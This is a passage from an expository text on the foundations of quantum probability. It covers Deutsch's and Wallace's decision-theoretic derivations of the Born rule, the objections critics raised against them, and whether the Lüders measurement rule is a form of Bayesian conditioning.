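3. Both games are equal superpositions of a loss of 10 and a loss of 40, so Deutsch gives them the same value. Then V − 50 = −V, and V = 25.

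The player now values a bet with an unpredictable result at the average of its payoffs. Deutsch describes this as deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'".

### From equal to unequal amplitudes

Substitutability extends the result to four equal amplitudes. Suppose the payoffs are 9, 11, 40 and 20. An equal game between 9 and 11 is worth 10, and one between 40 and 20 is worth 30. The four-way game is therefore worth as much as an equal game between 10 and 30, which is 20. Repeating this step extends the result to eight outcomes, sixteen, and so on.

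Deutsch uses the rule for four equal amplitudes to find the value of a game with three. Suppose the three payoffs are 9, 11 and 40, and let v be the game's value. Deutsch adds a fourth outcome with the same amplitude and a payoff of v. By the rule for four outcomes, the enlarged game is worth (9 + 11 + 40 + v)/4. But the player can also see it as a game that leads either to the three-way game, worth v, or to a payoff of v. If everything a game can lead to is worth v, so is the game. Hence (60 + v)/4 = v, and v = 20. The same reasoning extends the rule from any power of two down to smaller numbers of outcomes.

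Now return to the qubit with amplitudes √(2/3) and √(1/3). Deutsch adds an auxiliary system, here one with three levels, and lets it interact with the qubit:

1. If the qubit is up, the auxiliary system goes into an equal superposition of levels 1 and 2. If the qubit is down, it goes into level 3. The amplitude √(2/3) splits into two parts of size √(2/3) × 1/√2 = 1/√3, and the amplitude for down is already 1/√3.
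2. The player receives a side payoff of +1 for level 1, −1 for level 2 and 0 for level 3. After up, this side game is worth 0 by the pivotal result. After down, it pays 0 for certain. It therefore adds nothing to the value of the whole game.
3. By additivity, the two payoffs together amount to a single payoff of 11, 9 or 40. These three outcomes have equal amplitudes, so the game is worth 20.

The squares enter in step 1 because quantum evolution preserves the sum of the squared amplitudes. When an amplitude spreads evenly over m levels, the amplitude on each level is smaller by a factor of √m. An outcome with twice the squared amplitude can therefore split into twice as many parts of the same size.

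This method covers squared amplitudes that are fractions. For the others, Deutsch bounds the value from above and below. Suppose the squared amplitude of the outcome that pays 10 is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A slight physical change to the system can lower it to exactly 0.707 by moving some amplitude to the outcome that pays 40. The player cannot object to a change that can only improve her payoff, so her original game is worth at most 18.79, the value of the new one. An opposite change, to 0.708, shows that it is worth at least 18.76. Fractions closer to 1/√2 bring the two bounds as close together as we like.

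The last step is to show that phases do not affect the value. A device that changes only the phases of the outcomes cannot affect what the player receives if it acts after the measurement. The final state is the same if the device acts before the measurement, so the value is the same too. It follows that, for any pure state, the value is the sum of each payoff times its squared amplitude. Deutsch extends this to mixed states by treating the system as part of a larger one in a pure state.

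### The objections of Barnum and his colleagues

Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) argued in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* that the derivation contains probability from the start. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, had proved theorems, independent of quantum theory, about agents with complete, transitive preferences among all games. If such an agent also obeys some further axioms, which need not mention probability, she behaves as if she gave each outcome a probability and maximised expected utility. A player with a value for every game therefore already has probabilities, even if she doesn't call them that.

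In *Everettian Rationality* (2002), Wallace accepts this on Deutsch's behalf. He adds that Deutsch has not derived uncertainty either, because the decision theory Deutsch uses applies only to people who are already uncertain. However, Savage's theorem does not determine the probabilities, since it allows an agent to assign 99/100 to heads on a coin that looks fair. A proof that she must use the Born rule's probabilities would still be a major result.

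Barnum and his colleagues also deny that Deutsch has done that much. The two games he equates in step 3 are different, since one pays −40 on up and the other pays −10 on up. His notation labels each outcome by its payoff, so both games look like the same superposition. With the outcomes labelled separately, his principles yield only this equation:

value (10 on up, 40 on down) + value (40 on up, 10 on down) = 50.

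To get 25, he must also assume that swapping the payoffs of outcomes with equal amplitudes changes nothing. None of his stated principles implies this. If up always occurred, for example, the first game would be worth 10 and the second 40, and the equation would still hold.

Barnum and his colleagues identify the missing assumption as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, by which we should treat alternatives as equally likely if nothing distinguishes them. But up and down differ in many ways. Anyone who ignores those differences because the amplitudes are equal has already assumed that amplitudes determine probabilities. Barnum and his colleagues prefer to rely on Gleason's theorem.

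### Equal weight for every outcome

The equation above holds for any two amplitudes, equal or not. Barnum and his colleagues ask why the player may assume that a swap makes no difference when the amplitudes are 1/√2 and 1/√2, but not when they are √(2/3) and √(1/3). If she assumed it in both cases, she would value every game at the plain average of the payoffs whose amplitudes are not zero. This rival probability rule gives each of n possible outcomes a probability of 1/n, so it values the game with payoffs of 10 and 40 at 25.

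Barnum and his colleagues believed that this counting rule satisfies all of Deutsch's assumptions, in which case those assumptions could not single out the Born rule. They could not be sure, because Deutsch never defined substitutability precisely for quantum games. Applying the rule to Deutsch's auxiliary system helps decide whether it satisfies his assumptions. The table also includes a rule that makes probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude's size.

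| Rule | Qubit alone, paying 10 or 40 | With the auxiliary system, paying 11, 9 or 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Born rule | 20 | 20 |
| Counting rule | 25 | 20 |
| Fourth-power rule | 16 | 20 |

The side payoffs of +1, −1 and 0 are worth nothing under all three rules. By substitutability, the player should not care whether they are part of the game, but a player who follows the counting rule values the game at 25 without them and at 20 with them. She can avoid the conflict by applying her rule in two stages, first to the qubit and then to the side game, which gives 25 again. But the same physical events also count as one measurement with three results, and applying her rule to that measurement gives 20.

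The example therefore refutes the counting rule only if we assume that a physical process has the same value however we describe it and divide it into stages. An agent can reject this assumption and hold that the chance of down falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when somebody subdivides the other outcome. Her probabilities would then be contextual, as Barnum and his colleagues point out.

The example does not support the swap itself. All three rules give 20 in the last column because they treat equal amplitudes equally. A player who thinks that the first outcome always occurs rejects even this equal treatment, so she will not accept that the side game is worth nothing.

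### One process under two descriptions

Wallace's repair derives the swap from the same premise. Prepare the qubit with equal amplitudes for up and down, and use a detector that pays 10 on up and 40 on down. Between the two, insert a device that turns up into down and down into up. We can describe this arrangement in two ways:

- The device is part of the preparation. It leaves the equal superposition unchanged, so the game is the original one, which pays 10 on up and 40 on down.
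- The device is part of the detector. A qubit that starts as up now pays 40 and one that starts as down pays 10, so the game is the one with the payoffs swapped.

Since there is only one process, the two games have the same value, which is 25 by the equation above. The argument does not work for unequal amplitudes, because the device then changes the state. With amplitudes of √(2/3) and √(1/3), it shows only that swapping both the amplitudes and the payoffs leaves the game's value unchanged, which is true under the Born rule.

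The repair needs another assumption, which Wallace calls *measurement neutrality*. A rational agent is indifferent between two physical processes if both prepare the same state, measure the same quantity and pay the same rewards. Without this assumption, she might value the swapped game differently when a plain detector carries it out. The assumption excludes real alternatives, though it sounds trivial that the workings of a detector do not matter as long as it works. For example, one device might produce a single record of down and a trillion different records of up. A follower of the counting rule who wins on up is almost sure of winning with this device, but has an even chance with an ordinary one.

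Simon Saunders, in *Derivation of the Born Rule from Operational Assumptions*, also derives the Born rule, but without decision theory. He considers experiments in which a system can travel along several channels that can be blocked individually. Each channel, when it is the only one open, always gives the same outcome. One example is a neutron interferometer that sends two spin states along separate arms and then recombines them. The state changes on its way to the detector, so the same experiment has several correct descriptions, depending on where along the path one specifies the state. Saunders assumes that the outcomes have probabilities, and that some formula gives their average from the state, the measured quantity and the list of outcomes. He requires this formula to give the same average for every description of an experiment. If it also varies continuously with the state, it must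 be the Born rule.

In *On an Argument of David Deutsch*, the statistician Richard Gill also assumes that results have probabilities. He treats these as long-run frequencies because he sees no place for rational gamblers in a physical theory. He identifies two invariance assumptions in Deutsch's proof. The first is that transforming the state is equivalent to transforming the measured quantity in the opposite way, as with the swapping device. The second is that measuring a function of a quantity is equivalent to measuring the quantity and applying the function to the result.

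This second assumption is true almost by definition if the function only relabels the results. But the step with the auxiliary system also discards the result for the auxiliary level, which merges different results into one. Gill points out that assuming invariance for functions that merge results already means assuming the conditions of Gleason's theorem. In his view, the completed proof is an easier proof of Gleason's result from stronger assumptions.

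Gill conjectured that the Born rule follows from invariance under relabelling, invariance under a joint transformation of state and measurement, and the rule that an eigenstate gives a certain result. The fourth-power rule is a counterexample. It gives certainty for eigenstates, and it depends only on the sizes of the amplitudes, which neither relabelling nor a joint transformation changes. It fails when results are merged, as the table shows.

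### Why Deutsch needs many worlds

Wallace argues that Barnum and his colleagues misread the proof because Deutsch did not state clearly which version of quantum theory he meant. In the textbook version, a quantum state evolves smoothly and predictably until a measurement, when it collapses at random to one of the possible results. Without the probabilities, this theory has no account of what happens in a measurement, so a collapse that follows the counting rule would fit it just as well as one that follows the Born rule.

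In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed removing collapse. Suppose a detector registers "up" for an up qubit and "down" for a down qubit. If the qubit starts in a superposition, the smooth evolution takes the qubit and detector into a superposition of both records. An observer who looks at the detector joins the superposition. On the *Everett* or *many-worlds interpretation*, this state describes two branches, each with a version of the observer who sees one result. Interference between the branches is negligible, so neither version notices the other. The *weight* of a branch is its squared amplitude. One clear sign that Deutsch assumes this picture is his statement that his player, if asked whether random processes occur, will answer "no".

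The Everett interpretation allows no separate law about measurement results, so the only question is how someone who expects to branch should act. It treats Saunders's neutron device and Wallace's qubit device as ordinary physical processes, and the theory determines which quantity each one measures.

It also changes the status of the swap. Wallace compares the quantum case with a symmetric die. We call the six faces equally likely because of the symmetry, but only one face lands upwards, so something about the throw must have broken the symmetry. To derive the chances, we have to assume a probability distribution over throws. In a many-worlds universe, an equal superposition leads to one branch where the player gets 10 and one where she gets 40, and the same is true after a swap, so nothing breaks the symmetry.

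The repaired proof therefore does not carry over in full to a theory with one world. In Bohm's theory, an equal superposition can be symmetric while the particle itself is on one side. Swapping the payoffs then gives a different situation, and a player who knew the particle's position would prefer one game to the other. She could assume that the particle is equally likely to be on either side, but that is what she wanted to prove. Saunders finds that it is enough to assume that the quantum state alone determines the distribution of particle positions, because the rule relating them then has to be the Born rule. Valentini's proposal, mentioned in the previous section, denies this weaker assumption. In theories where collapse is a physical process, the probabilities might depend on details of the collapse, and Saunders concludes that the Born rule has to be assumed.

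In a one-world setting, then, the Born rule follows if we assume that results have probabilities and that these depend only on the state and the quantity measured. Those are substantial assumptions about physics. An Everettian can argue that rational preferences have nothing to depend on besides the state and the quantity measured.

The proof is also of little use to those who take quantum states to be beliefs, including Caves, Fuchs and Schack, three of the five critics of 1999. Deutsch's player knows the state before she prices any bet, whereas on their view a state summarizes an agent's prices. Wallace notes that Gleason's theorem suits them better, since it derives the state from probabilities.

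Everettians have their own difficulty, which Wallace calls the incoherence problem. If the player knows that every result will occur, it is unclear what she can be uncertain about. Saunders answers that she should expect to become one of her successors without knowing which. Lev Vaidman places the uncertainty after the branching, before each version of the player has looked at the result.

### Wallace's axioms

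*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) replaces Deutsch's principles with a longer list of weaker ones. The new proof does not need additivity, which Wallace had observed would make it rational to stake one's house on a one-in-a-million chance of winning Europe's annual output. The agent chooses among *acts*, physical processes that leave versions of her with various rewards. Wallace assumes that she can arrange branches with any weights, give any reward in any branch, and erase the record of a result while keeping the reward. Her preferences must meet six conditions.

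| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She can rank all acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| Diachronic consistency | If her successors would all rather continue with one plan than another, she prefers that plan now. |
| Microstate indifference | She ignores microscopic details that make no difference to anything she could control or care about. |
| Branching indifference | She does not mind an event that only multiplies her branches and leaves every reward as it was. |
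| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical states that her acts produce. |
| Solution continuity | Very small changes to two acts do not alter her preference between them. |

In the earlier example, the successor who received 10 can now undergo another quantum event that splits her into two equal branches, each still with 10. She does not mind, by branching indifference, so by diachronic consistency the original agent does not mind either. The game with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 is therefore as good as one with three equal branches that pay 10, 10 and 40. Finally, the successors erase every record except the reward. Any two games that give each reward the same total weight then end in the same physical state, so by state supervenience they are equally good. The side payments of +1 and −1 are no longer needed.

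From there, Wallace builds the agent's utilities as classical decision theory does. If she is indifferent between receiving a reward for certain and playing a game that gives the best reward with weight 0.4 and the worst with weight 0.6, the reward has a utility of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. He then proves that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, calculated with the branch weights. Measurement neutrality, previously an axiom, is now a consequence.

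Mathematicians have written little about the formal proof. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, found some problems in it, suggested corrections and rewrote the argument to make it easier to check. He notes that Wallace's requirement that the events on which the agent bets form a Boolean algebra is stronger than it looks, because it means they cannot include both Z up and X plus. This is reasonable for the records of finished measurements, which Wallace relies on *decoherence*, the process that suppresses interference between large-scale alternatives, to select. The agent's bets are therefore classical, and the quantum part of the theory lies in the acts that lead to them.

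### Agents who break the axioms

Most critics accept that the theorem follows from the axioms but deny that a rational person has to obey them. They usually argue this by describing someone who seems sane but ignores branch weights.

The simplest example is an agent who counts branches. Wallace replies that she cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency, as the table of rules above illustrates. He adds that she could not carry out her policy anyway, because decoherence does not produce a definite number of branches. The number depends on how finely one chooses to distinguish between large-scale situations. This is a strong reply to the counting rule, but it leaves open whether other policies are equally unworkable.

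The philosopher Huw Price objects that an Everettian's choices affect many people, her successors, and that it may be wrong to let one of them suffer so that the others prosper. Wallace answers that she can express much of this concern by giving bad outcomes a very low utility. If she would refuse any improvement for the others, however small the weight of the suffering successor's branch, she violates continuity. Classical decision theories exclude infinitely bad outcomes in much the same way.

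Finkelstein, one of the five critics of 1999, sharpens this objection in *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) with an agent he calls the Egalitarian. She values each dollar equally, but among games with equal expected utility she prefers the one whose rewards differ least, so she would choose an equally weighted $2 or $3 over an equally weighted $1 or $4. She violates diachronic consistency because she cares about equality between successors who do not care about each other. Wallace defends that axiom by arguing that branching happens trillions of times a second, so an agent at odds with her future selves could not carry out any plan. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions that often, and that people reasonably have concerns their future selves will not share. The physicist Adrian Kent also disputes Wallace's claim that agency would be impossible.

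I find no knock-down answer here on either side, but the Egalitarian's case is better than the counting rule's.

The axiom forbids every conflict between an agent and her successors, but Wallace's defence shows only that such conflict cannot be the general rule, not that every instance is irrational.

Finkelstein's Optimist, who is similar to Kent's "future self elitist", cares only about the best reward on offer, because she expects to be the successor who receives it. She prefers a game that always pays $1 to one that always pays $0, but she is indifferent between them if the second game has any branch that pays $1, however small its weight. She therefore violates both continuity and diachronic consistency. Her policy would also require her to know whether a weight is exactly zero, which nobody can know.

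His Stoic bases a strategy on this limit on knowledge. He reasons that in some branch of every game, all the money in the universe tunnels into his pocket, and he expects to be the successor who receives it. He is therefore indifferent between all games, which satisfies all of Wallace's axioms. The theorem applies to him only trivially, with a constant utility. Wallace's lemmas about weights assume that the agent prefers at least one reward to another when choosing between acts that deliver them for certain, and the Stoic has no such preference. Finkelstein objects that an extra axiom to exclude him would serve only to rescue the Born rule. This objection is weaker than it seems, because classical theories of choice also give no guidance to an agent who is indifferent to everything.

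Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky raised a different problem in 2007. Believers in the theory know in advance that, after a long series of measurements, some successors will have seen frequencies far from the Born rule's. Wallace compares these successors to people in a country whose government admits to watching one person in ten million at random. Anyone being watched should suspect that the government is lying, although about six people in Britain would be mistaken. Unlucky people exist in a single large universe too. In *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath accept that the observers who see such frequencies are merely unlucky if the theory is true, but add that if these observers count such frequencies against a theory, they have to question the Everettian one.

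### What the theorem says about chance

Brown and Ben Porath also doubt that Wallace has justified noncontextuality. His version forbids an agent to value the same act differently under two descriptions, which is hard to dispute, but Gleason's theorem needs noncontextuality across measurements that nobody can perform together. Wallace answers that erasing the records turns two such procedures into the same act, and that the agent is indifferent to the erasures. Brown and Ben Porath find a contextual agent less obviously irrational than Wallace does. They prefer the defence given by the philosopher Christopher Timpson, who argued that nothing in the physics of measurement would make the probabilities depend on the context. They do credit Wallace's theorem with covering a single qubit, which Gleason's does not.

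The largest claim for the theorem concerns David Lewis's *Principal Principle*. Under this principle, if you know that the objective chance of an event is 0.3, your degree of belief in it should be 0.3. Most philosophers who believe in objective chances postulate this link. Wallace and Saunders argue that many-worlds quantum theory explains it, since branch weights are physical quantities and the theorem shows that they should guide belief just as chances are supposed to.

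Brown and Ben Porath reply that this argument cannot justify the principle, because it already uses the principle to identify weights as chances. They see no need for objective chances. On their reading, which they believe is also Deutsch's, the only probabilities are an agent's degrees of belief, and the theorem shows how the physical state and rational preference together fix them. They call the argument a sophisticated form of the principle of indifference, one that Laplace would recognise. Barnum and his colleagues had identified the principle of indifference in the argument in 1999 and treated it as a flaw. Whether it is a flaw depends on whether the quantum state completely describes the world, because only then do equal amplitudes guarantee that there is no hidden reason to favour either outcome.

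## Is the change of state on measurement a form of Bayesian updating?

The arguments so far concern the prices an agent sets before a measurement. Once she sees the result she needs new ones. Suppose a sharp measurement gives the outcome with projection P. The *Lüders rule* replaces her state ρ with

PρP / Tr(ρP).

The denominator is the probability she gave the outcome, and dividing by it makes the trace 1 again. According to Sudbery's *Whose projection postulate?* (2024), Paul Dirac proposed the rule in 1930 for systems in a pure state. Physicists often credit it to John von Neumann, but Sudbery says von Neumann's 1932 theory differs from it and applies only in special cases. Gerhart Lüders published the general version in 1951.

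### Conditioning written with matrices

As in the Monty Hall game, the Lüders rule is ordinary conditioning when ρ and P commute. Suppose an agent at the horse race gives Ash, Birch and Cedar probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learns that Cedar lost. Multiplying her diagonal ρ on both sides by P, the projector onto Ash and Birch, sets Cedar's entry to zero. Dividing by the remaining total of 0.8 then gives 0.625 for Ash and 0.375 for Birch.

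In *Von Neumann's Projection Postulate as a Probability Conditionalization Rule in Quantum Mechanics*, Bub (1977) rewrote classical probability theory with operators and found that conditioning takes the same form as the Lüders rule. He concluded that the Lüders rule is conditioning for events that do not form a Boolean algebra.

Von Neumann's rule instead spreads the probability evenly over whatever the result leaves open, so it would give Ash and Birch 0.5 each and discard the agent's opinion that Ash is the better horse. The same happens in a three-level quantum system with amplitudes √0.5, √0.3 and √0.2 when a measurement reveals only that the system is not in level 3. The table gives the probabilities of three events that this result leaves open. The last is the line halfway between levels 1 and 2, which does not commute with either.

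| Event | Before | Lüders rule | Von Neumann's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Level 2 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Halfway between levels 1 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.984 | 0.500 |

The Lüders rule divides every entry in the "before" column by 0.8, the probability of "not level 3". The ratio between the probabilities of any two of these events therefore stays the same, even if no single measurement can test both.

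Bub applied the comparison to the double-slit experiment, treating a photon's passage through the barrier as a measurement whose result is "slit 1 or slit 2". The Lüders rule leaves the photon in a superposition of the two, which produces the interference seen in experiments, whereas von Neumann's rule leaves an equal mixture, which produces none.

### Why no other state will do

Bub compared only these two rules. The proof that no third rule keeps the ratios comes from a lemma of Enrico Beltrametti and Gianni Cassinelli, and *Derivation of the Born Rule and Operational Quantum Formalism* (2026) gives a short version:

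1. Let σ be a density operator that gives P probability 1. Because σ is positive, it has no entries outside the subspace of P.
2. If σ keeps the ratios, the probability it gives to any line inside that subspace is the old probability divided by Tr(ρP).
3. Two Hermitian matrices that give the same probability to every line are the same matrix. The Lüders state meets both conditions, so σ is the Lüders state.

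In the example, the rows for levels 1 and 2 fix the diagonal entries of σ, and the halfway line fixes the real part of the entry that links them. One more line, with a complex amplitude, fixes the imaginary part.

A betting argument supports the ratio condition. Every event Q inside P commutes with P, so one measurement can settle a bet on both. The Dutch book argument for refundable tickets then works as it does for classical events, and it forces the agent to price a ticket on Q, refundable if P fails, at Tr(ρQ)/Tr(ρP). *Bayesianism, Conditional Probability and Laplace Law of Succession in Quantum Mechanics* (2021) combines this use of coherence for commuting events with the uniqueness lemma to derive the Lüders rule.

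Two derivations avoid the ratios. The first uses the matrix gambles from the section on the Born rule. Calling off a gamble G unless P occurs turns it into PGP. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) shows that a single definition of a called-off gamble gives Bayes' rule for classical payoffs and the Lüders rule for quantum ones. The second derivation treats updating as the smallest revision that makes the outcome certain. For a pure prior, *Sufficiency of the counterfactual account of Lüders' rule* (2025) notes that the Lüders state is the state closest to the prior that makes the outcome certain, because it comes from an orthogonal projection.

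The betting argument has a gap. The bookie settles the refundable ticket with one measurement that distinguishes Q, the rest of P, and everything outside P, but the Lüders rule normally concerns two devices in succession, with the system passing to the second after the first gives the result P. If the first device scrambles the system, an agent should not bet by the old ratios, and no bookie can exploit her for departing from them. Bub allows for this by treating the scrambling as a further change beyond conditioning, with von Neumann's rule as the most extreme case.

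### Where the likeness ends

For a sharp measurement on a qubit, each outcome is a single line, so the ratio condition has nothing to say and the Lüders state is the line itself, whatever the prior. Start with ψ and measure Z and X in turn:

| Order | First result | Second result, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z up, then X plus | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| X plus, then Z up | 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.467 |

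The classical derivation of Bayes' rule equates these two products. Here they differ, so it fails.

Order dependence alone does not show that a rule is un-Bayesian. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on evidence that leaves the agent unsure. In Leifer and Spekkens's example, seeing a jellybean by candlelight raises the probability that it is red from 1/3 to 2/3. If a second glance puts that probability at 0.4, the agent ends at 0.4, but if the glances come in the opposite order, she ends at 2/3. Gyenis argues in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey's rule is still a kind of Bayesian learning. However, the order matters there because the evidence is uncertain. Each result on the qubit is definite, and classical conditioning on two definite results gives the same probabilities in either order.

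The second difference is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. An agent who has just measured Z and found up is sure that another Z measurement would give the same result. If she measures X instead, either result lowers her probability for Z up from 1 to 0.5. Classical conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1, because if P(A) = 1 then P(A and B) = P(B), so P(A given B) = 1.

In classical updating, the agent's prior is also the average of the posteriors she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This fails for ψ and an X measurement. The possible posteriors are plus, with weight 0.933, and minus, with weight 0.067. Their average is the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.5), whereas the prior has 0.75 and 0.25 on the diagonal. So the agent's probability for Z up falls from 0.75 to 0.5 once she knows that somebody has measured X, even if she never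 hears the result.

### Refinement and rotation

Christopher Fuchs asked in *Quantum Mechanics as Quantum Information (and only a little more)* (2002) whether collapse really is a more violent change than Bayes' rule, or only looks like one because of the way physicists write it down. His answer starts from the averaging property. The operators E₁, E₂, … of any measurement sum to the identity, so

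ρ = √ρ E₁ √ρ + √ρ E₂ √ρ + …,

where √ρ is the positive matrix whose square is ρ. The trace of each term is the Born probability of that outcome. Dividing each term by its trace gives a set of density operators whose weighted average is exactly ρ. On learning the outcome, the agent picks out the corresponding term, as a classical Bayesian does. Fuchs calls this a refinement of her belief. It generally gives a different state from the Lüders rule, but the two states have the same eigenvalues, so a unitary operation, which for a qubit is a rotation, always takes one to the other.

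Suppose the prior is a matrix with Z weights 3/4 and 1/4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an X measurement gives plus. Then √ρ has 0.866 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and every entry of the projection E for plus is 1/2. The product √ρE√ρ has rows (0.375, 0.217) and (0.217, 0.125). Its trace is 0.5, the probability of plus, and dividing by that gives rows (0.75, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.25). This is the density operator of ψ = (√3/2) up + (1/2) down. The outcome minus gives the state (√3/2) up − (1/2) down, and the equal-weight average of the two density operators is the prior.

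The direction of ψ is 60 degrees from up, and plus is 90 degrees from up, so a 30-degree rotation completes the change:

| Stage | Probability of Z up | Probability of X plus |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After the refinement | 0.75 | 0.933 |
| After the rotation | 0.5 | 1 |

The refinement also resembles Bayesian learning in that it does not increase the agent's uncertainty on average. Fuchs proves this for any measurement that discards no information, using von Neumann entropy as the measure of uncertainty. In the example, the entropy falls from 0.81 bits to zero. The rotation does not affect the entropy, which depends only on the eigenvalues.

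When the measurement is made on a distant partner, the change of state can be the refinement alone, with no rotation. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two qubits in the state (√3/2)(up, up) + (1/2)(down, down). Bob's qubit, taken alone, then has exactly the prior above. If Alice measures X on her qubit and finds plus, Bob's goes to ψ. Fuchs shows that the change is a refinement alone in general for measurements on a distant partner, provided the pair starts in a pure state. On this view, Alice's measurement changes only what somebody who knows the result should expect in Bob's laboratory.

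At the opposite extreme, the prior is already a pure state, such as ψ. Every term in the sum is then a multiple of ψ, so no outcome refines the prior, and the jump from ψ to plus is entirely rotation. Fuchs accepts this and says that such an agent learns nothing new about the system and only changes what she can predict.

### What the rotation is

The oldest reading is that measuring X disturbs the qubit. The two-qubit example seems to confirm it, because the rotation is absent when the measuring device never touches the qubit in question. But the size of the rotation depends on the agent's prior as well as on the device:

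| Prior before the outcome X plus | Refined state | Rotation to plus |
|---|---|---|
| Up and down, weights 1/2 and 1/2 | plus | none |
| Up and down, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | ψ | 30° |
| ψ | ψ | 30° |
| Up | up | 90° |

Three agents with different priors can see the same click from the same device and need rotations of 0, 30 and 90 degrees to update their states. If states are beliefs, the angle cannot measure a physical disturbance of the qubit, because that would be the same for every agent. The angle could measure this only if one of the priors were the qubit's true state, which contradicts the view that states are beliefs.

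Bub (2010), in *Quantum Probabilities*, also treats the loss of information as unavoidable but does not explain it mechanically. If Bob could learn the Z, X and Y probabilities of a single qubit, and so its state, without changing it, he could make copies of the qubit. With enough copies, he could work out which measurement Alice had made on its entangled partner, so Alice could signal to him instantly. In a theory with non-classical states and no such signals, extracting this information must therefore be irreversible. Bub compares the loss to length contraction in relativity, which follows from the geometry of space and time and requires no force. The argument explains why some loss must occur, but the loss counts as a kind of conditioning only if one accepts Bub's view that a conditioning rule may discard information.

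Fuchs describes the rotation as a "mental readjustment" of the agent's beliefs. *Classical Extensions, Classical Representations and Bayesian Updating in Quantum Mechanics* points out that the agent can equally well leave the refined state unchanged and rotate her reference measurements instead. In the example, she would keep ψ and treat a later Z measurement as one tilted 30 degrees further from ψ, so the probability of "up" would again be 0.5.

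This reading suits someone who takes states to be beliefs, but Bayes' rule does not supply the rotation. The refinement depends only on the prior and the operator for the outcome, while the rotation also depends on what the device does afterwards. For example, a device could measure X and then turn the qubit back by 30 degrees, to ψ after plus and to its mirror image after minus. For an agent with Z weights of 3/4 and 1/4, that device produces pure Bayesian updating, though it would not for most other agents. An agent therefore needs an opinion about how the device acts on the qubit, and no coherence argument determines what that opinion should be. Fuchs argues that if it were an objective fact that a device leaves the qubit in the state plus after a click, that state would be objective too. He concludes that the description of the device must also be the agent's judgement.

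Leifer and Spekkens deny that the Lüders rule is conditioning. Bayesian conditioning revises beliefs about one thing, whereas the Lüders rule starts with beliefs about the qubit before the measurement and ends with beliefs about the qubit after it. A similar classical rule would apply to an observer who may knock a die over while reading it. To bet on how the die now lies, she must combine what she read with how likely she thinks she was to tip it.

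They split the rule into a prediction followed by conditioning. For ψ and an X measurement the steps are these:

1. Before hearing the result, the agent works out what to believe about the qubit after the measurement. This takes her from ψ to the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.5).
2. She hears the result. The matrix is 0.933 times the state plus and 0.067 times the state minus, and the result plus picks out the first term.

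The second step is Bayesian in every respect. Averaging over the possible results gives back the prior, which is now the matrix from step 1. The second step also doesn't undo any certainty. If the qubit started as up, her probability for finding up afterwards had already fallen to 0.5 in step 1, before any result arrived. The two orders of measuring Z and X involve different predictions, so 0.375 and 0.467 need not agree.

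A careful classical observer can read the die without disturbing it, so step 1 changes nothing and the whole rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In quantum theory, a measurement that gives information about a qubit must disturb it. Leifer and Spekkens prove this by letting the qubit be half of a maximally entangled pair. A measurement that disturbed nothing would leave the pair maximally entangled, and a maximally entangled pair is uncorrelated with anything else. The record of the result would then be uncorrelated with the qubit's partner, so it would carry no information about the qubit.

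Their reading explains more than the other two. It traces all three differences to one source and gives a reason why they are absent from classical probability. But it makes the Lüders rule partly a claim about what measurements do to things, and that claim holds only for some devices. On their account, Fuchs's refined state is still useful for retrodiction, because it describes what the agent should now believe about the qubit *before* the measurement.

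### Rédei's objection

The philosopher Miklós Rédei argued in 1992 that the difficulty goes deeper than the Lüders rule. He considered inference from a part to a whole, in which an agent has background beliefs about a whole system, acquires new beliefs about some of its quantities, and has to infer the rest. She uses a *conditional expectation*, a map that replaces each quantity with her best estimate of it, given the quantities she has access to. Classically, these estimates average to her prior expectation.

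In quantum theory such a map may not exist. By Takesaki's theorem, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states in full, it exists exactly when a certain family of transformations, determined by the prior, takes every accessible quantity to an accessible quantity. For the qubit with Z weights of 3/4 and 1/4, these transformations are rotations about the Z axis. They leave Z unchanged but move X, so the map exists for an agent who learns about Z but not for one who learns about X. In the X case, her best estimate of the Z score is 0 whichever result she gets, so her estimates average to 0 rather than the prior mean of 0.5.

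Rédei also proposed a stability condition as a constraint on rational inference, and argued that non-commuting quantities violate it in general. Valente (2007), in *Is there a stability problem for Bayesian noncommutative probabilities?*, replies that the argument does not apply to quantum mechanics, and offers a solution for the more general probability spaces where the condition does fail.

Leifer and Spekkens instead question whether the conditional expectation is the right quantum counterpart of conditional probability. For two systems A and B, a conditional expectation onto A reproduces the agent's joint state only if A and B are uncorrelated. The reason, which is close to their theorem on disturbance, is that the map must leave every possible state of A unchanged, so what it adds about B cannot depend on A. A rule that cannot represent any correlation is a poor candidate for conditional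 probability, whether or not it is stable. Their replacement is a nonlinear map, to which Rédei's proof does not apply. They concede that this is not a refutation, because the stability condition fails only for systems with infinitely many levels and they have worked out their formalism only for finite ones. They also doubt that any single quantum counterpart will have all the properties that people value in classical conditional probability.

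## Is there a quantum version of Bayes' rule?

Fuchs's refined state is a tool for *retrodiction*, which means inferring an earlier condition from later evidence. For classical variables, Bayes' rule handles every case of it. Suppose a bit is 1 with probability 1/4 and then travels down a noisy line that flips it one time in ten. The prior and the error rate give a joint distribution for what went in and what came out:

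| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Input 1 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
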